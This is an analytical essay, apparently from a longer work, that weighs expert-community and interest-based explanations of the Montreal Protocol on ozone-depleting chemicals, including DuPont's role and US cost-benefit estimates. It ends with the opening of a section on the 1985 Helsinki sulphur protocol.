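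The bans reduced CFC production only temporarily, because other uses were growing. By 1984, American and world production had passed pre-ban levels, according to a 2011 summary of Edward Parson's 1993 chapter *Protecting the Ozone Layer*.

In March 1985, thirty-four countries agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to share research and adopt unspecified policies against harmful activities. It mentioned CFCs only in an annex. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about 40% lower in the southern spring than in the 1960s. This seasonal loss became known as the ozone hole.

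Governments began negotiating a protocol in late 1986, and it was signed in Montreal on 16 September 1987 by 24 countries and the European Commission. They agreed to cut five CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1999. They also controlled three halons, bromine compounds used mainly to fight fires, and restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that did not join.

The parties strengthened the protocol in London in 1990, agreeing to eliminate CFCs and creating a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. Later revisions raised the number of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

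### A shrinking forecast and an unexplained hole

Expert forecasts of ozone loss fell sharply in the years before governments agreed on the Vienna Convention in 1985. According to Pielke's *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, the US National Academy of Sciences projected in 1979 that 11–16% of the ozone would disappear over about a century, then lowered the range to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1983. Rowlands's *International Regime Formation*, a doctoral thesis on ozone and climate politics, likewise describes 1980 to 1985 as a period of diminishing concern.

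The forecasts were uncertain because the chemistry was complicated. Haas counts at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 photochemical processes in the stratosphere, and most models included about 150 or fewer of them. The results also depended on assumptions about future sales. If modellers assumed that CFC emissions would grow by 2.5% a year instead of 1.2%, the projected harm to public health rose by 90%.

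None of the models had predicted the ozone hole. Computers processing American and Japanese satellite data had rejected the very low readings as errors. Japanese scientists published the first report of the seasonal loss in 1984 but did not recognize its importance. After the British findings appeared, some researchers suspected chlorine, while others suspected changes in air circulation or solar activity.

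The science was still unsettled when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that during the talks most scientists had regarded the Antarctic ozone hole as an anomaly. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes. Models predicted that, at existing emission levels, there would be no global loss for at least another twenty years. An expedition was measuring chlorine over Antarctica during the Montreal negotiations, but its preliminary results came out about two weeks after the signing.

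The evidence became much stronger in March 1988, when an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported small but significant ozone losses over the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986. Governments had already agreed to the first cuts on the basis of a theory and a warning, and they had much better measurements when they tightened the treaty.

### Haas's community and its posts

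Haas based his account on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, and on files from UNEP and the US State Department. He writes that the epistemic community consisted of atmospheric scientists and "concerned policymakers". UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the people he had in mind, along with unnamed officials in two offices of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

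| Employer | Members |
|---|---|
| UNEP | Mostafa Tolba, executive director; Peter Usher, atmosphere programme |
| EPA | Lee Thomas, head of the agency |
| US State Department | John Negroponte, assistant secretary; Richard Benedick, his deputy |
| NASA | Robert Watson; Richard Stolarski |
| American universities | Sherwood Rowland; Mario Molina; Ralph Cicerone; Michael McElroy; Steve Wofsy |
| European institutes | Paul Crutzen (Germany); Joseph Farman (Britain) |

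Ten of the community's fourteen members worked in the United States. None worked in France, Japan or the Soviet Union, whose governments initially opposed controls. The community was therefore barely transnational, and where its members worked fits well with the United States taking the lead.

The list also includes policymakers. Negroponte and Benedick were diplomats, and Thomas ran a regulatory agency. Haas's definition allows this if they shared the scientists' causal beliefs and standards of evidence. But counting officials as members because they favoured controls, and then crediting the community with their support, is circular in the same way as the Mediterranean study. Evidence about people who held their views before they had any say over policy, such as Molina and Rowland, is safer.

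Haas says members used methods ranging from persuading individuals to capturing the channels through which governments make decisions. They gathered evidence, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both form their policies. In the United States, scientists at NASA and the universities supplied the case for action, and officials at the EPA and the State Department turned it into a negotiating position. By 3 November 1986, the State Department had a paper setting out principles for the protocol. Its later position papers defined a country's consumption as production plus imports, minus exports and any amount destroyed.

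The community influenced other governments less directly. Haas considers influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, to be its most important achievement, because those two changed the circumstances in which everyone else had to decide. A foreign government could then accept controls without believing the American scientists. For much of the world, Haas's explanation therefore depends on American political and commercial power as well as shared knowledge.

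The United States also tried persuasion. Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, describes a campaign through American embassies in which scientists travelled abroad to argue for regulation. American environmental groups worked in Europe and Japan as well. In Britain they won so much attention from television, newspapers and members of parliament that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them.

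Industry had the same kind of access in the European Community. Benedick recalls that company executives often served on official delegations and that the Americans came across a Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. The Community's position began to soften partly because membership of the committee that drafted it rotated. The committee consisted of the past, present and future chairs of the environment ministers' council, and Haas notes that it could support stricter controls once Britain was no longer a member. Britain could still block a decision in the full committee, which worked by consensus.

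European governments agreed to stricter limits after the treaty. A British expert group reported on the ozone layer in 1987 and 1988, and in March 1989 the European Community's twelve members agreed to ban the chemicals. This sequence fits Haas's explanation better than the bargaining before Montreal does, because domestic expert advice and better evidence came before the new position.

### The American review of 1987

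In the spring of 1987, officials in the Interior Department and the White House budget and science offices nearly overturned the position that the State Department and the EPA were already presenting to other governments. They doubted the science and objected to the cost. The cabinet-level Domestic Policy Council reviewed the position, and the dispute went to President Reagan, who decided in June to support a strong treaty. Benedick's testimony mentions only "unexpected late controversy from within the U.S. administration".

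The experts' allies held the two offices that wrote the negotiating position, which is what Haas means by capturing a channel, but they did not hold the offices that could overturn that position. Benedick had not expected the challenge, which suggests that a fairly small group had made the policy without first winning over the rest of the administration.

Haas can point out that the position survived, as his theory predicts when experts stay in their posts and continue to agree. However, Reagan made the decision, and his advisers also had estimates of skin cancers and costs to consider. Congress also applied pressure. Bills introduced in the Senate in 1987 would have cut American CFC use unilaterally and restricted trade with countries that did not follow. At a hearing that May, Senator John Chafee asked Benedick whether the bills had helped in the talks, and Benedick said yes.

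In Haas's account of the Mediterranean, experts needed to control only the environment ministry. The ozone rules threatened a large industry, so other parts of government took an interest and the experts needed allies outside their own offices. The ozone case is probably the more useful guide to subjects with high economic stakes.

### Litfin on framing

Karen Litfin's 1994 book *Ozone Discourses* questions the idea that experts establish what is true and then pass it on to governments. According to India Environment Portal's review of the book, *Science backs the politically correct*, she argues that knowledge and power shape each other and that competition between bodies of knowledge decided the ozone negotiations. She emphasises "knowledge brokers", people close to policymakers who select and present scientific findings.

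The uncertain forecasts gave these people considerable freedom in how they presented the problem. An official could describe it as a 2–4% loss of ozone over a century, or as chlorine that was building up and would remain for decades. Both descriptions were accurate, but the second made delay look much more dangerous. How serious the problem appeared also depended on whether they assumed a growth rate of 1.2% or 2.5%, and atmospheric chemistry could not determine which rate to use.

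How ozone depletion was described also mattered. Scientists had first called it a gradual thinning. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, argues that the image of a hole, which spread in 1986, made it seem more urgent. The hole was over the Antarctic, while the treaty dealt with long-term loss over the whole planet, and nobody had yet shown that the two had the same cause.

Haas could reply that his theory already includes interpretation as its middle stage. Rowland, who according to Grundmann coined the term "ozone hole", was a founding member of the epistemic community. On this view, Litfin has described in detail how such a community works.

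This explains well who did the framing, but not why one framing won. Rowland had wanted controls since 1974, and his causal beliefs changed much less between 1983 and 1987 than the response to them did, so those beliefs alone cannot explain the change in response. Litfin's argument has a weakness too, because identifying a successful framing afterwards is much easier than predicting which one will succeed.

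### Grundmann on advocates and uncertainty

Grundmann objects that, strictly speaking, no epistemic community existed before scientists began to write joint assessments in the mid-1980s. There were a few advocates, such as Rowland, Molina and later Crutzen, who combined scientific judgements with political demands. Many of Rowland's colleagues considered him an extremist in the 1970s and early 1980s. In Grundmann's account, these advocates became more credible as events seemed to confirm their claims, and they succeeded by alarming the public rather than by first securing agreement among scientists.

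The rival assessments of the early 1980s support him. There were six, commissioned by the European Community, NASA, the National Academy, UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the British government. Watson told Grundmann that industry and others used the differences between them, so he worked to replace them with a single international assessment. About 150 scientists contributed to the result, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, which appeared in three volumes in 1986. Grundmann accepts that governments used such reports to justify controls but doubts that the reports drove them to act.

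Grundmann gives more weight to public attention. He quotes Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the negotiations, as saying that the American delegation constantly used the media to pressure reluctant Europeans. Lang was not sure whether the European Community moved because of this pressure or because of a change of mind within it. The press figures do not settle the question either. Grundmann found eight articles in the *New York Times* from the weeks before the signing and only two reports in the German press, so publicity was greater in the country that already favoured controls.

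Haas has a good reply, because even if the community formed only with the joint assessment, the assessment came out before governments began to negotiate the protocol. In December 1986, UNEP's ozone committee gave the negotiators a summary of its February assessment and a policy paper it had agreed on in August. Haas could add that the community's members had to agree that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, but not on how much ozone would be lost or what had caused the ozone hole.

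That reply works for Montreal but not for the earlier bans on spray cans, which a few advocates, a campaigning organisation and consumers helped bring about without an established expert consensus. It also lowers the standard for consensus to agreement that a mechanism exists, which alone cannot explain why governments chose a 50% cut over a freeze.

Grundmann and Benedick disagree about what scientists had agreed on by 1988. Benedick says the Ozone Trends Panel established beyond dispute that CFCs and halons were responsible for ozone loss. Grundmann, citing Litfin, says the panel agreed that ozone was declining globally but not on why. They may be referring to different losses, since the large loss over Antarctica and the small one elsewhere needed separate explanations. McElroy, whom Haas counts as a member of the epistemic community, told Congress in October 1987 that there was no longer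 reason to doubt that industrial chlorine was largely responsible for the Antarctic change.

### Parson on which assessments mattered

In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, Parson distinguishes scientific assessments from studies of what industry could do. He describes two such studies from 1979. One, by the Rand Corporation, concluded that the United States could cut its use of CFCs by at most 25% at any price. The other, by a committee of the National Academy, put the limit at 50%. Both reinforced industry's case against controls, in the same year that the academy forecast an ozone loss of up to 16%. Supporters of controls lacked the technical knowledge to answer these studies, and ten years of deadlock preceded the Montreal Protocol.

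The scientific assessments seem to have helped in a different way. According to the summary of Parson's 1993 chapter, science defined key parts of the agenda, and international institutions made it harder to obstruct the talks with spurious scientific disagreement. This supports the case for Watson's effort to produce a single report. The WMO goes further and calls the assessments the basis for negotiating both ozone treaties, although it helped produce those assessments.

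No major new assessment appeared while the final bargain took shape. NOAA, the US agency for ocean and atmospheric science, lists none between *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* and the Ozone Trends Panel's report. Yet in February 1987 Lang thought a cut of 10–20% over the next decade was the most governments could manage, and seven months later they agreed to 50%. UNEP held a scientific meeting in 1987 to compare model predictions under various control strategies. This may have helped, since it bore directly on the choice before the delegates, but the politics changed more than the science in those months.

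Experts had a clearer effect after the Montreal Protocol. Parson's chapter *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003) traces two alarming claims from 1985, of extreme seasonal ozone loss in Antarctica and of large losses worldwide. Scientists reached initial answers on both in the year after the protocol, and the results spread the demand for eliminating CFCs completely.

A technology panel then showed governments how to cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals. Most of its members came from firms that used the chemicals, and they worked in separate groups on refrigerants, solvents, foams and sprays. The panel repeatedly reported that deeper and faster cuts were possible, and Parson writes that these judgements usually proved accurate or even cautious. Its members also spread the solutions they found within their own industries, so the panel helped create the options it described.

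Haas could count the panel as a case of institutionalisation, because the treaty gave experts a permanent role and governments kept following their advice. But Parson says that firms sent their best people mainly because they faced a 50% cut and needed help to meet it. The panel's organisers chose members partly for their divergent commercial interests, so that they would check one another's claims. Such a group does not clearly meet Haas's requirement of common values, however expert and influential it is. Binding limits also came before useful expert cooperation, which is the reverse of Haas's usual order.

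### Timing, stringency and the American lead

The expert account is strongest in explaining why governments knew they had an ozone problem. Nobody could see the damage, and without atmospheric chemists no government would have linked refrigerators to damage in the stratosphere. Rowlands similarly argues in his thesis that scientific consensus is necessary for a regime but not sufficient.

Scientists' influence also explains part of the timing. Concern weakened as the forecasts fell and revived after the ozone hole appeared in 1985. That year Thomas took over the EPA and Benedick became chief negotiator, and the United States began to lead in early 1986. Haas predicts this order of events. But outside pressure also affected the timing. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, reports that a petition written by the environmental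 lawyer Alan Miller compelled the EPA to adopt its ozone action plan. Miller advised on the paper, so this is partly his own account. Even so, sympathetic officials were not solely responsible for the agency's new policy.

Expert advice does not explain why governments chose a 50% cut in CFCs in 1987, because the models did not point to that figure and scientists had not yet agreed on what caused the ozone hole. Governments had to decide how much to spend to guard against a danger that scientists could describe but not measure reliably. The later decision to eliminate CFCs fits Haas's account much better, because new findings showed that the first treaty was too weak and expert panels told governments what they could do about it.

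The American lead looks like his best evidence, given where the experts worked and which offices they held. But Grundmann points out that American producers had lost business to the 1978 ban and complained that their European competitors had an unfair advantage, which gave them a reason to want international rules. The two explanations are hard to separate here because the scientists Molina and Rowland had campaigned for that ban, and so had helped to create the industry's later interest in a treaty.

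## The ozone treaty explained by costs, vulnerability and industry

The other explanation of the Montreal Protocol is that a government's position depended on how much skin cancer its people stood to suffer and how expensive it would be to give up CFCs. That expense looked different once the largest producer saw that it could profit from replacing them. American producers' wish for their foreign competitors to face the same rules is also central to this explanation. Ozone was one of the two cases in which Sprinz and Vaahtoranta first tested their theory against figures for individual countries.

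### Skin cancer as a measure of vulnerability

*The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* measures ecological vulnerability by skin cancer rates from the mid-1970s, about a decade before governments negotiated the protocol. It combines these rates with abatement costs to sort countries into its four types, then compares the types with what governments asked for in the talks. The early dates rule out any influence of a government's later position on the cancer rates, a risk that remained for Haas's measure of expert influence in the Mediterranean.

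The authors also tried to credit governments only with what they knew at the time. It became clear only after 1987 that ozone was thinning most towards the poles. In the early 1980s, a government could expect more ultraviolet radiation but had little reason to think its own country would get an unusual share. Expected harm therefore differed between countries mainly because of differences in the people exposed.

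The authors acknowledge that skin cancer has other causes, but they had too few countries to separate those causes statistically. They also had no mid-1970s rates for Austria or the Netherlands. Lee-Taylor (2026), in *Effects of Ozone-Depleting Substances on Ultraviolet Radiation and Skin Cancer Rates*, compared Australia with the United States and found that differences in radiation only partly explain Australia's much higher rates. *Study investigates how ozone depletion affects UV related health effects*, a summary from ARPANSA, Australia's radiation safety agency, adds that the study's model greatly underestimated the gap between the two countries. Inherited skin type, exposure habits and how doctors diagnose the disease probably account for much of the rest.

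The cancer rate may still be a reasonable measure of what a country had to lose. Lee-Taylor estimates that ozone depletion raised rates of illness caused by ultraviolet radiation by a similar proportion in both countries, less than 5%. If the increase is 4% everywhere, a country with 100 cases per 100,000 people gets 4 more, and a country with 300 gets 12 more. A fair-skinned population that spends a lot of time outdoors therefore suffers more from the same loss of ozone, even if ozone loss didn't cause its high cancer rate. The measure is misleading mainly where doctors find more cancers because they look harder, which makes a country appear more vulnerable than it is.

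### The early movers and the two misfits

In their 2002 review, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta wrote that their ozone predictions were "largely borne out". The early proposals for controls fit their theory well. In autumn 1983, Finland, Norway and Sweden submitted a draft annex to limit and reduce the use of CFCs, and a Dutch expert proposed controls a year later. Expert forecasts of ozone loss were falling at the time, and nobody had yet reported the ozone hole.

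None of the fourteen people Haas listed as members of the epistemic community worked in those four countries, which counts against his prediction about first movers. The three Nordic countries had fair-skinned populations and no domestic CFC producers, so they stood to gain from controls and had little to lose. Haas's list names only the most prominent people, and less famous scientists may have advised the Nordic ministries. Even so, the Nordic proposals are some of the better evidence for the interest-based explanation.

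West Germany and the United States were harder to explain. The figures made West Germany a dragger and the United States an intermediate, yet both supported large cuts by the end of the negotiations. The paper calls both placements problematic.

The falling cost of giving up CFCs may explain West Germany's position in 1990, but it explains the country's position in 1987 much less well. In 1990 the government promised to phase out CFCs by 1995, having concluded that substitutes for nearly all uses were close to commercial production. The theory predicts this kind of change when technology improves. But in May 1987, when the substitutes were further from the market, *Nature* was already reporting that the country was moving towards eliminating CFCs by 2000.

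The American misfit is more serious because the United States led the campaign for cuts and was home to the largest producer. A test that counts countries gives it the same weight as Finland, so a theory could classify nearly every other country correctly and still fail to explain why there was a strong treaty. Haas's experts also held the most important posts in the United States, but American estimates of costs and benefits suggest that interests help explain why it led, as well as why other countries followed.

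### What the United States expected to gain

The EPA published its main cost-benefit study, *Regulatory Impact Analysis: Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*, in 1988. It compared a scenario without controls with one in which the United States alone applied the protocol's limits and one in which the protocol took effect internationally. The money figures are in 1985 dollars and cover only the United States.

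| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Benefit to the United States | – | $1,363 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |

The losses in the first column are far larger than the 2–4% the National Academy forecast in 1983, because the EPA assumed that CFC use would keep growing. Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths, many among people not yet born. A government that cared only about the next few decades would have counted a much smaller benefit.

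In the earlier notation, D is $3,575 billion and C is $21 billion, so C/D is about 0.006. A government that accepted these figures should have backed the protocol if it saw even a 1% chance that the harm was real. A 2% chance would have justified acting alone, so the United States was a pusher by its own estimates.

The scheme probably classifies the United States as an intermediate because it defines "high" cost relative to other countries. Americans used a lot of CFCs, so giving them up could look expensive by comparison. But $21 billion, spread over many decades, was only about half of one per cent of what the American economy produced in 1985, and an above-average cost can still be trivial compared with the damage it prevents.

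The EPA's study came out after the treaty, so it cannot show what officials believed when they chose their position. The American policy review of 1987 is better evidence. Benedick recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the president's Council of Economic Advisers compared the costs and benefits of controls during that review. Some officials objected to the expense, but the council found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, by either the EPA's or the industry's cost estimates.

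Later estimates of the benefit are also very large. Scientific American's *Landmark Ozone Treaty Could Prevent More Than 400 Million Cases of Cancer* reports that the treaty could prevent 443 million skin cancers in the United States by the end of the century, as well as 63 million cases of eye damage that might have required cataract surgery.

With these figures, the interest-based explanation can account for the American position, but it then depends on experts. The forecasts of ozone loss came from atmospheric models, and the EPA, where Haas's community had members, used them to estimate deaths and dollar amounts.

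If the benefits far exceeded the costs for Americans, the same should have been true for the British and the French, yet their governments resisted. Those governments may have trusted the forecasts less. They may also have given more weight to a few chemical companies' profits than to their populations' health decades later. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta measure cost as a share of national income, which does not distinguish a loss spread over millions of consumers from an equal loss to one powerful firm.

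### Why CFCs stopped being a good business

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history written with help from DuPont officials, reports that in the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of America's capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. The company responded to Molina and Rowland's warning by paying for research and asking regulators to wait two or three years. It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

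DuPont's customers began to abandon CFCs before the federal government banned their use in non-essential sprays in 1978. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and others followed. As much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business was suddenly at risk.

The loss of the spray market left American producers with more factories than they needed. They could not raise prices, which stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give its large customers substantial discounts. Meanwhile Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20% of the world market because of the American ban.

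DuPont spent about $70 million looking for CFC substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its chemists found several, but all were either too toxic or too expensive, and nobody would pay more for a substitute while CFCs remained legal and cheap. DuPont stopped funding the work in the early 1980s, when forecasts of ozone loss were shrinking and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules.

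International limits offered a way out of this weak market. Maxwell and Briscoe explain that even a cap on production would make customers in growing markets worry about supply and start looking for alternatives. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the two most common CFCs. Making them would require difficult chemistry and investments of hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep small competitors out and profit margins high.

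Buyers could afford the increase because CFCs were a small part of the cost of most products that contained them. If a hypothetical $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFC and the substitute cost ten times as much, the refrigerator would cost $518, an increase of less than 4%. The extra expense was spread thinly over millions of buyers, while a handful of producers would collect the gains. The rule could therefore benefit the industry that had the most to say about it, even though it raised costs for the country.

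### What changed DuPont's position in 1986

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to reassess the danger. They used models and assumptions similar to those in the international assessment that the WMO helped produce, and added the industry's production figures. Those figures showed that refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the loss of the spray market, and that sales would probably keep rising by several per cent a year. In almost every scenario they tried, that growth would cause significant ozone loss. They concluded that production should stop growing, and senior managers agreed.

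DuPont announced its support for international limits in September 1986, after helping to persuade an alliance of American producers and users to announce the same change first. The reassessment came about three months before the new policy, which is consistent with science having changed the company's mind, but most of the new evidence was about sales. Every other producer already had access to the chemistry in the models.

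The profit motive alone cannot explain the timing either. CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, and DuPont already knew that substitutes would cost more. Yet DuPont helped organise the opposition in 1980, when the EPA proposed to extend its rules beyond sprays and eventually ban CFCs, so something else must have changed between then and 1986.

The threat of American regulation is the most likely explanation. By 1986 the ozone hole had alarmed the public, and EPA officials were saying that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine from accumulating. Maxwell and Briscoe report that Steed and the director of the industry alliance thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. An international treaty was better for DuPont than a domestic law because it would also bind ICI and Atochem, and DuPont had already seen what happened when only American firms faced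 a ban.

On this account, experts influenced DuPont indirectly. Scientists and sympathetic officials made regulation likely, and the prospect of regulation changed what was profitable. DuPont then changed its position, which did not require it to share the EPA's values.

DuPont's demands suggest that commercial interests mattered at least as much as the reassessment. The company wanted 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs, while the EPA wanted 10. It also supported the protocol only after American officials assured it that the terms would not favour European producers. In public, it maintained that the evidence justified limiting growth but not an immediate reduction. This position was consistent with its scientists' advice and also gave the company time to develop substitutes.

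The company's second change of position, in March 1988, looks more like a response to science. McFarland was the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel. As soon as the panel published its findings, he and Steed recommended that DuPont end nearly all production, and within a week senior managers had announced a complete phase-out. DuPont manager Dwight Bedsole later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week.

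Maxwell and Briscoe doubt this version. They argue that DuPont had been moving towards substitutes for two years and that the announcement only accelerated the change. Managers also expected the panel's findings to bring faster regulation and wanted the credit for acting first. An ICI executive said at the time that everyone already knew CFCs had no future. If managers did not discuss money that week, it may have been because they had settled the commercial question in 1986.

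A later dispute separates the two motives more clearly. DuPont planned to replace some CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone but still contain chlorine. It expected them to meet as much as 40% of future demand. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, DuPont warned Congress that other technologies were not ready. Yet in 1991 it urged the EPA to end CFCs sooner, citing new measurements of the ozone layer. By then it was abandoning CFCs and was about to sell HCFCs. Both positions had some technical merit, but DuPont's business plans explain them more easily than its view of the atmosphere does.

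Regulation turned out to be less profitable than DuPont had hoped. Electronics firms, which bought some of its most profitable CFCs as solvents, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted HCFCs. This does not weaken the claim that the company acted for profit in 1986, because that claim depends on the profit DuPont expected at the time.

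Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary for the treaty. Their history supports this for the United States. The claim is harder to establish for the treaty as a whole, because a single case cannot show what would have happened without one of the three.

### How firms' choices affected governments

Falkner gives business a larger role, particularly in the treaty revisions between 1988 and 1995. He argues that firms had "technological power", meaning that their research and investment decisions determined which options governments thought feasible. No government seriously considered setting up its own programme to find substitutes. Ministers depended on the chemical companies to tell them what could replace CFCs and how soon.

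His history shows that governments and industry influenced each other. DuPont revived its research on substitutes in 1986, but it spent the largest sums, more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, after governments had signed a treaty that guaranteed a market. Once the firms had committed themselves, their progress made it easier for governments to demand faster cuts.

HCFCs, the transitional substitutes for CFCs, provide the best evidence that national positions followed industry's plans. DuPont, Atochem and the Italian firm Montedison all expanded HCFC production while also developing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. ICI moved more decisively to HFCs and told the British government that an early switch was practical. By the early 1990s, Europe and the United States had almost swapped roles. Most European countries were pressing for an early end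 to some HCFCs, while the United States was more reluctant.

Governments on both sides had access to the same international assessments, so a difference in scientific knowledge does not explain this reversal well. France did not join the European campaign, which makes sense given Atochem's plans. Italy is harder to explain, because Montedison had made the same choice as Atochem, but Falkner names only France as an exception.

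The episode also shows a gap in the simplest version of the interest-based explanation. Britain had not become more vulnerable to ultraviolet radiation than the United States, but its main producer now hoped to sell different chemicals. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta allowed for this commercial motive, but their four types do not account for it separately. On ozone, the motive seems to have been strong enough to change a country's position while its measured vulnerability and costs stayed much the same.

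Falkner's argument explains the original 1987 bargain less well. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations but could not prevent it. Most industries that used CFCs took no active part until after the signing. Firms could shape what governments thought possible, but even a large producer with a sympathetic government could not always block an agreement.

### Whether countries would have cut CFCs anyway

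A country that gains from a healthy ozone layer may still prefer others to pay for it. The economist Scott Barrett examines this problem in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), using the EPA's figures. The United States was large enough to benefit from acting alone, at least for some decades, but a small country's cuts would have made almost no difference to the ozone above it. In the earlier notation, the small country's D was close to zero unless other countries' behaviour depended on its own, so it had a reason to stay outside the treaty and benefit from other countries' cuts.

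Barrett argues that the protocol dealt with this by changing the incentives. It could enter into force only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world CFC consumption in 1986, had ratified it, so no early member risked acting with only a few others. Its restrictions on trade with non-members made staying out more expensive as membership grew. Suppose joining costs a country 10 units, and staying out costs it half a unit of lost trade for each member. The country would stay out if there were 10 members, because that would cost it only 5 units, but it would join if there were 30, because staying out would cost 15.

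The trade rules alone could not bring in every developing country, because some had large domestic markets and rising demand. Industrial countries still consumed more than 80% of CFCs, and poorer governments objected to paying for a problem they had hardly caused. The fund the parties created in London in 1990 was a side payment to meet this objection. Industrial countries also promised to help with access to technology but refused to make licensing compulsory, and that refusal protected DuPont and its rivals. This explanation does not depend on atmospheric scientists having influenced ministers in developing countries.

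The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997) that the original Montreal Protocol may have been largely symbolic, recording reductions that governments were already prepared to make. In their model, each country takes other countries' efforts as given and reduces its emissions only as far as its own benefit justifies. Data on the cuts that 61 countries made in the late 1980s were consistent with this model, and richer countries tended to cut more.

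If they are right, state interests explain these years very well, and neither diplomacy nor a network of experts deserves much credit for the first cuts. But the treaty could still have influenced cuts that came before its strictest limits, because companies knew those limits were coming. Maxwell and Briscoe quote an environmental manager at an electronics firm who said "the writing was on the wall" and that it was better to move at the firm's own pace. A country's emissions could also fall, whatever its government thought, because a foreign supplier had decided to leave the business.

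The study covers the years when rich countries were making their first and cheapest reductions. Barrett's argument about trade rules and payments concerns the harder task of bringing in countries that would otherwise have stayed out and keeping production from moving to them. Murdoch and Sandler could therefore be right about the early cuts in Europe and North America even if Barrett is right about the treaty's later growth.

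### Sebenius on winning coalitions

James Sebenius's critique of Haas, *Challenging Conventional Explanations of International Cooperation* (1992), appeared in the same special issue as Haas's study of the ozone treaty. Sebenius sees the members of an epistemic community as unusual coalition partners because they are mainly interested in getting a policy adopted rather than in making money from it. They must recruit enough allies to win and also prevent or overcome a blocking coalition.

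He uses an idea from the study of negotiation, the zone of possible agreement, which is the set of deals that every necessary party prefers to no deal. Experts can enlarge the zone by showing a government that doing nothing is more dangerous than it had thought. Negotiators can enlarge it by adding money, trade rules or extra time. Agreement among scientists will not produce a treaty if the zone is empty. Even if the zone is large, the parties may fail to find it unless someone points out the danger.

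The members of the ozone coalition wanted different things. Rowland and Molina wanted to protect the atmosphere. DuPont wanted a market for expensive substitutes and the same rules for its European rivals. The Council of Economic Advisers saw a very good return on public money, and developing countries wanted someone else to pay for the change. The scientists' evidence was enough for some members, but others joined only when the terms suited them. The 50% cut in the first treaty was too weak for the EPA, which had wanted a complete phase-out within a decade, but DuPont could accept it.

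Sebenius's approach explains why Rowland's warning had more effect in 1986 than in 1974, since by then DuPont, the largest producer, had become a possible ally. It also explains why DuPont did not become one in 1980, when CFC profits were already poor but the threat of regulation was weaker. The approach is easier to apply in hindsight, since almost any successful treaty has a winning coalition behind it. To predict anything, a researcher would have to list who could block an agreement and what would change their minds. In 1985 that list would have had to include DuPont, ICI, Atochem and the White House budget office. Only DuPont would have been likely to respond to the prospect of selling a substitute at ten times the price while its own government threatened to ban CFCs.

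## The 1985 sulphur protocol

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which winds can carry hundreds of kilometres before it reaches the ground as acid rain or in dry form. Unlike CFCs, sulphur does much of its damage in particular neighbouring countries. Sprinz's *The Impact of International and Domestic Factors* (1992) estimates that 93% of the sulphur falling on Norway in 1985 came from abroad or from background sources, compared with 15% in Britain. Some governments therefore had much more to gain than others from cuts abroad, which makes acid rain a useful second test of the interest-based explanation.

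### A cut of 30%

Sprinz's dissertation, *Why Countries Support International Environmental Agreements* (1992), traces the dispute to Svante Odén, a Swedish soil scientist who argued in the 1960s that British emissions were harming Sweden's environment. In 1979 European and North American governments agreed on a framework convention, but it set no firm limits because West Germany and Britain resisted them. By 1983 West Germany had changed sides and, with Austria and Switzerland, backed a Nordic proposal to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. Ten countries promised that cut at a conference in Ottawa in March 1984 and became known as the 30% Club.

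The Helsinki Protocol of July 1985 turned the promise into a treaty. Each party had to reduce its annual sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed its borders, by at least 30% from the 1980 level by 1993. The second option helped only very large countries such as the Soviet Union, which could cut emissions near its western border and leave plants further east alone. Canada and 20 European countries signed. Britain, Poland, Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Romania, Spain, Yugoslavia and the United States did not.

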